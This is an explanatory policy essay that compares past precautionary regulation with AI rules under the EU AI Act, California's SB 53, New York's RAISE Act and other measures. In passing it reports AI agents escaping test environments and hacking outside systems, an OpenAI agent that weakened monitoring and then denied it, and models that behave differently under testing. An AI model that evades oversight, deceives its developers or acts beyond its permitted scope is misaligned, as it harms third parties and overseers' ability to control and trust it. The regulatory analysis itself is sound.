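In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, Maynard points out that many false alarms cannot be counted. If a company abandons a new drug because of a worrying laboratory result, nobody will ever find out whether the drug was safe. Missed warnings are easier to count because they leave victims. Maynard adds that nobody knows how often regulators get things right.

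The agency's choice of cases has the same weakness. Its editors chose topics with help from an advisory board and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in environmental and occupational health. They then asked people long involved in each subject to write about it. Although this produces expert histories, it is a poor way to learn how common an error is. Wiener and colleagues, writing about other research on precaution, warn that scholars who study only the best-known risks will misjudge regulation as a whole.

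Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that industry may have deliberately exaggerated the number of false alarms, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests. Even if so, 4 out of 88 is not the share of all precautions that proved unnecessary, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already complained about. The figure does show that many of the critics' examples were poor. Nobody can yet say whether regulators raise more false alarms or miss more warnings.

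### What separated good outcomes from bad

The table compares the cases on two points that seem to have mattered more than how frightening the scenario was.

| Case | Did anyone test the doubtful step? | Could officials easily change course? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, under containment | Yes | Mild false alarm |
| Reactor accidents | Partly, but nobody passed on the 1977 warning | Not once plants were built | Missed warning |
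| Nanoparticles | Yes, slowly and with little money | Yes | Slow response |
| GM crops | Yes, but the results changed little | No, for political reasons | False alarm about food safety |
| Swine flu | Partly, but officials went ahead anyway | Not for people already vaccinated | False alarm |
| Tobacco | Yes, but companies disputed the results | No, because millions were addicted | Missed warning |

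The best outcome came where scientists identified what they did not know, kept studying it under precautions and then revised the rules. Testing alone was not enough, because governments were slow to act on the plentiful evidence from research on GM crops and tobacco. These few well-known cases can't prove a general law any more than the European agency's cases could.

These cases support several steps of the procedure. Mapping each path to an accident helped nuclear engineers even though the total probability was unreliable. Considering which choices could be undone would have favoured storing the swine flu vaccine. Asking for evidence about each step separated the risks of nanoparticles from grey goo. But the procedure would not have helped much with tobacco, where the science was good enough to act on and the obstacle was a rich and influential industry.

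### Where AI differs

AI changes faster than any of these technologies. Scientists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in February 1975, and the NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. An AI rule left unrevised for that long would apply to systems that regulators had never seen when they wrote it. But evidence about some AI risks can also arrive faster. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, whereas researchers can test a model's hacking skills in days.

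AI also differs in who holds the evidence. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in universities or public institutes and competed to publish their discoveries first. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by making them a condition of its grants. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) does describe a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes even then. But AI companies pay for their own research and decide which results to release, so a regulator would need legal powers to get the kind of information that the NIH could largely read in journals. In this respect AI is closer to tobacco and oil. Testing is also harder because some AI models, unlike *E. coli*, behave differently when they are being tested.

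The risk that a technology will spread by copying predates AI. People feared recombinant DNA because bacteria copy themselves, and Brenner proposed using strains that could not survive outside the laboratory. Developers have no equally dependable way to stop a copied model from running on somebody else's computers. Published model weights resemble the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because people can stop releasing more but cannot recover what they have already released.

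## Which risks current AI laws single out

The NIH could attach its rules on recombinant DNA to research grants, but a government usually needs a law to control AI companies. That law has to state which risks it covers. Some laws list specific uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Others cover anything dangerous that the most capable models might do, or only disasters that exceed a set number of deaths or dollars in damage. The same model can therefore face heavy legal obligations in Europe and very light ones in the United States.

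### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices and lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies that supply AI for a listed use will have to manage its risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

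Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to the list. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To judge this, officials have to weigh 11 criteria, which include:

- how many people use the system or are likely to;
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown for example by documented reports to the authorities;
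- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- whether people can avoid relying on the system;
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the result;
- how large and how likely the benefits are.

This is a ranking method written into law. Officials compare each new use with uses already on the list, so they don't need to multiply doubtful scores. But the result depends on what lawmakers first put on the list. If they included one fairly harmless use, almost anything in the eight areas could qualify.

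The criterion on reversibility also does little to distinguish a wrongly refused benefit payment, which an office could correct in a week, from a death. Article 7 counts only harms to health, safety or fundamental rights, and officials must not treat any of these as easy to reverse.

### The Commission's first review

In May 2026 the European Commission published its first review of the lists, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Officials started with 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor of media reports had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU laws. They also set aside hypothetical incidents, in which AI had not yet harmed anyone, and examined about 30% of the total more closely.

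The European Commission added nothing to the high-risk list. It decided against adding AI tutors for people studying on their own, partly because it found no incidents involving them. It left companion chatbots, debt collection and political disinformation for further monitoring. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to make malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough, but promised to keep monitoring it.

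The review did identify one potential gap, AI systems that make sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Lawmakers banned such systems seven weeks later, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It also covers general image generators if users can easily make them produce this material and the supplier has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The Commission's method works well for harms that have already hurt people, but poorly for finding new dangers. It was narrower than it had to be, because Article 7 also lets officials consider serious concerns about harm that has not happened yet. The evidence was a year old when the review came out and ended before AI agents began breaking into outside systems, so those incidents cannot be considered until the next review.

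### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, even if they have caused no harm. It applies to "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

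The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
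2. loss of control;
3. cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also consider a wider range of risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI group, says these include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger. If the danger is above the level the developer has defined as acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests during development. It must also estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

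Signatories of the Code accept the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. In practice, they should consider where AI research and use are heading when they decide which risks to assess, which is a weak form of precaution. The Code's rule on methods is closer to the strong form, because a developer often has to use the best available methods unless it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones.

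The main weakness is that each developer decides what counts as an acceptable risk. Developers must justify their criteria and send them to the Commission's AI Office, but two companies could still test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them.

### The Commission's new powers

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may soon use some of these powers for the first time. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations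 during a test that was supposed to be simulated.

The Commission has so far only asked questions. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) reports that the companies' answers arrived on November 24. Officials had asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

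The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If that is correct, the law takes effect only after containment has failed, which is too late for the worst form of loss of control. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the escapes could themselves be evidence of poor risk assessment during internal research. This would give the Commission a reason to check precautions before an escape, but lawyers for the companies would probably dispute it.

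### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to models that developers trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

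- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires both harm of a certain size and one of the three kinds of conduct, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them as if any one were enough. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government.

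The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is somewhat arbitrary, as any such threshold would be. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, required more than 100. A lower threshold would make more sense for a duty to write reports than for a ban.

In SB 53, the legislature cited only "concern" that advanced AI could be capable of hacking, biological attacks and escaping control. The law does not require anyone to prove that a catastrophe is likely, and its duties are correspondingly light. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from using models internally. The law does not give officials the power to block a release.

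The standard for reporting incidents is much higher. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied doing so might qualify. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not, unless the agent involved had also deceived OpenAI.

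This is a serious gap, because near misses are often the best warning. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 hurt nobody, so a similar rule for reactors would not have required anyone to report it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a state department will review SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers and recommend changes. The review does not have to reconsider which risks count as catastrophic.

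### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That is much harder to show than a foreseeable risk, because a disaster with a 2% chance of happening is foreseeable but few people would call it probable.

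New York's governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference for developers is that New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no general federal law on these risks. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The accord's name therefore does not necessarily mean that it is about machines far more capable than people.

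Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Neither deadline establishes which risks the auditors must check for or what happens if they find a dangerous model.

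### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

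Involving a court has some merit, because blocking a model can cost a company billions of dollars and a judge can protect the company from an official acting on a hunch or a political grudge. But "imminent" is a demanding standard, which usually means that the harm is about to happen. Officials could have excellent evidence that a model would help novices build a biological weapon and still not know of anyone who planned to use it that way. By the time they did, it might be too late to recall the model's weights.

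Amodei's later proposal to block models above certain levels of ability would let the government act on test results, without waiting for a plot.

### A lawsuit built on warnings

Campaigners have also tried to stop AI development using laws that were not written for AI. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

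The warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew about a possible danger and went ahead anyway, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because the leaders have no better basis than other experts for estimating the chance of extinction. The nonprofits are asking for close to a ban on advanced AI, the measure that needs the strongest evidence, so they will need better evidence than quotations for each step leading to the harm.

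The suit could also discourage public warnings. If these warnings help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will tell executives to stop giving them. Laws that require developers to publish risk assessments would reduce this problem.

### Principles before law in Britain

Britain has no dedicated AI law either. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He singled out the danger that AI could begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

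A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. This order makes sense for limits on development, which could move to another country. It makes less sense for incident reporting, which Britain could require on its own at little cost. The reports would also help other governments decide what an international agreement should cover.

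### One model under three tests

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can help a moderately skilled criminal find flaws in a power company's software and write working attacks. Careful tests have confirmed this ability, but nobody has recorded any harm. The company used enough computing power to fall under both the European and Californian rules. The table compares how the laws apply to this model, with separate rows for the two parts of the EU's Act.

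| Rule | Does the danger count? | What follows | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | No | Nothing | A decision to list this kind of use |
| EU systemic risk | Yes | The company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release | Good evidence that the model adds little to what attackers can already do |
| California's SB 53 | Not if a person directs the attack | The company publishes its safety plan and reports as usual | A foreseeable disaster in which the model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
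| Anthropic's leaked bill | Probably not | The government cannot block the release | Evidence that a catastrophic attack is about to happen |

The strangest result is in California, where expert-level help counts when a person is making a biological weapon but not when they are attacking a power grid, even if both attacks would kill the same number of people. Lawmakers may have wanted to protect legitimate security work, since network defenders use the same skills as attackers. But the legislature named AI-enabled hacking as one of its concerns, and a criminal using a capable AI assistant is the most obvious form of it.

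It is also unclear what counts as meaningful human oversight. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI did most of the work, but the hackers chose the targets. A court might decide that choosing the targets was meaningful oversight. If so, a similar attack on a power grid would not be covered, however many people it killed.

Only the European rule on systemic risk would make the company deal with the danger before release. That seems the best of these results, because the tests are good evidence of the ability and a short delay would give software companies time to fix the flaws. The rule doesn't guarantee a delay, since the company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The Commission could step in if that standard was too lax, but it would need enough technical staff to recognise the problem.

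### Harms that fall between the categories

A thousand AI-assisted thefts of $5 million each would cost $5 billion, but each would fall far below California's threshold, because the law counts the damage from each incident separately. The law measures that damage in property, which might leave out most of the cost of a long blackout, since shops and factories could lose billions in sales without losing much property. The earlier draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered more of these losses.

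Gradual harms are even harder for these laws to cover. The World Internet Conference describes AI's effects on employment and education as accumulating slowly, so there is no single incident to report. The EU's AI Act will require a company that uses AI to sort job applications to take precautions, but it will impose no duties on a company for replacing its whole staff with AI.

A harm can be well known and still be missing from the high-risk list, as with companion chatbots. Several groups and one government raised them in the Commission's review. The Commission replied that existing bans might cover the most harmful ones, but most of the others do not match any use now on the list. If they do not fit any of the list's eight areas either, the Commission cannot add them on its own, and it does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

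The European definition of systemic risk probably excludes the decline of local journalism, even though it includes harm to society as a whole and so could in principle cover accumulative risks like this one. The risk also has to come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much less advanced model can summarise the news well enough to keep readers away from a local paper.

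The Commission could use its yearly review to look for harms that never produce a single dramatic incident. Its officials now sort incidents one at a time. They would be much more likely to notice such harms if they also tracked a few totals from year to year, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, the number of towns without a local newspaper and the number of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots.
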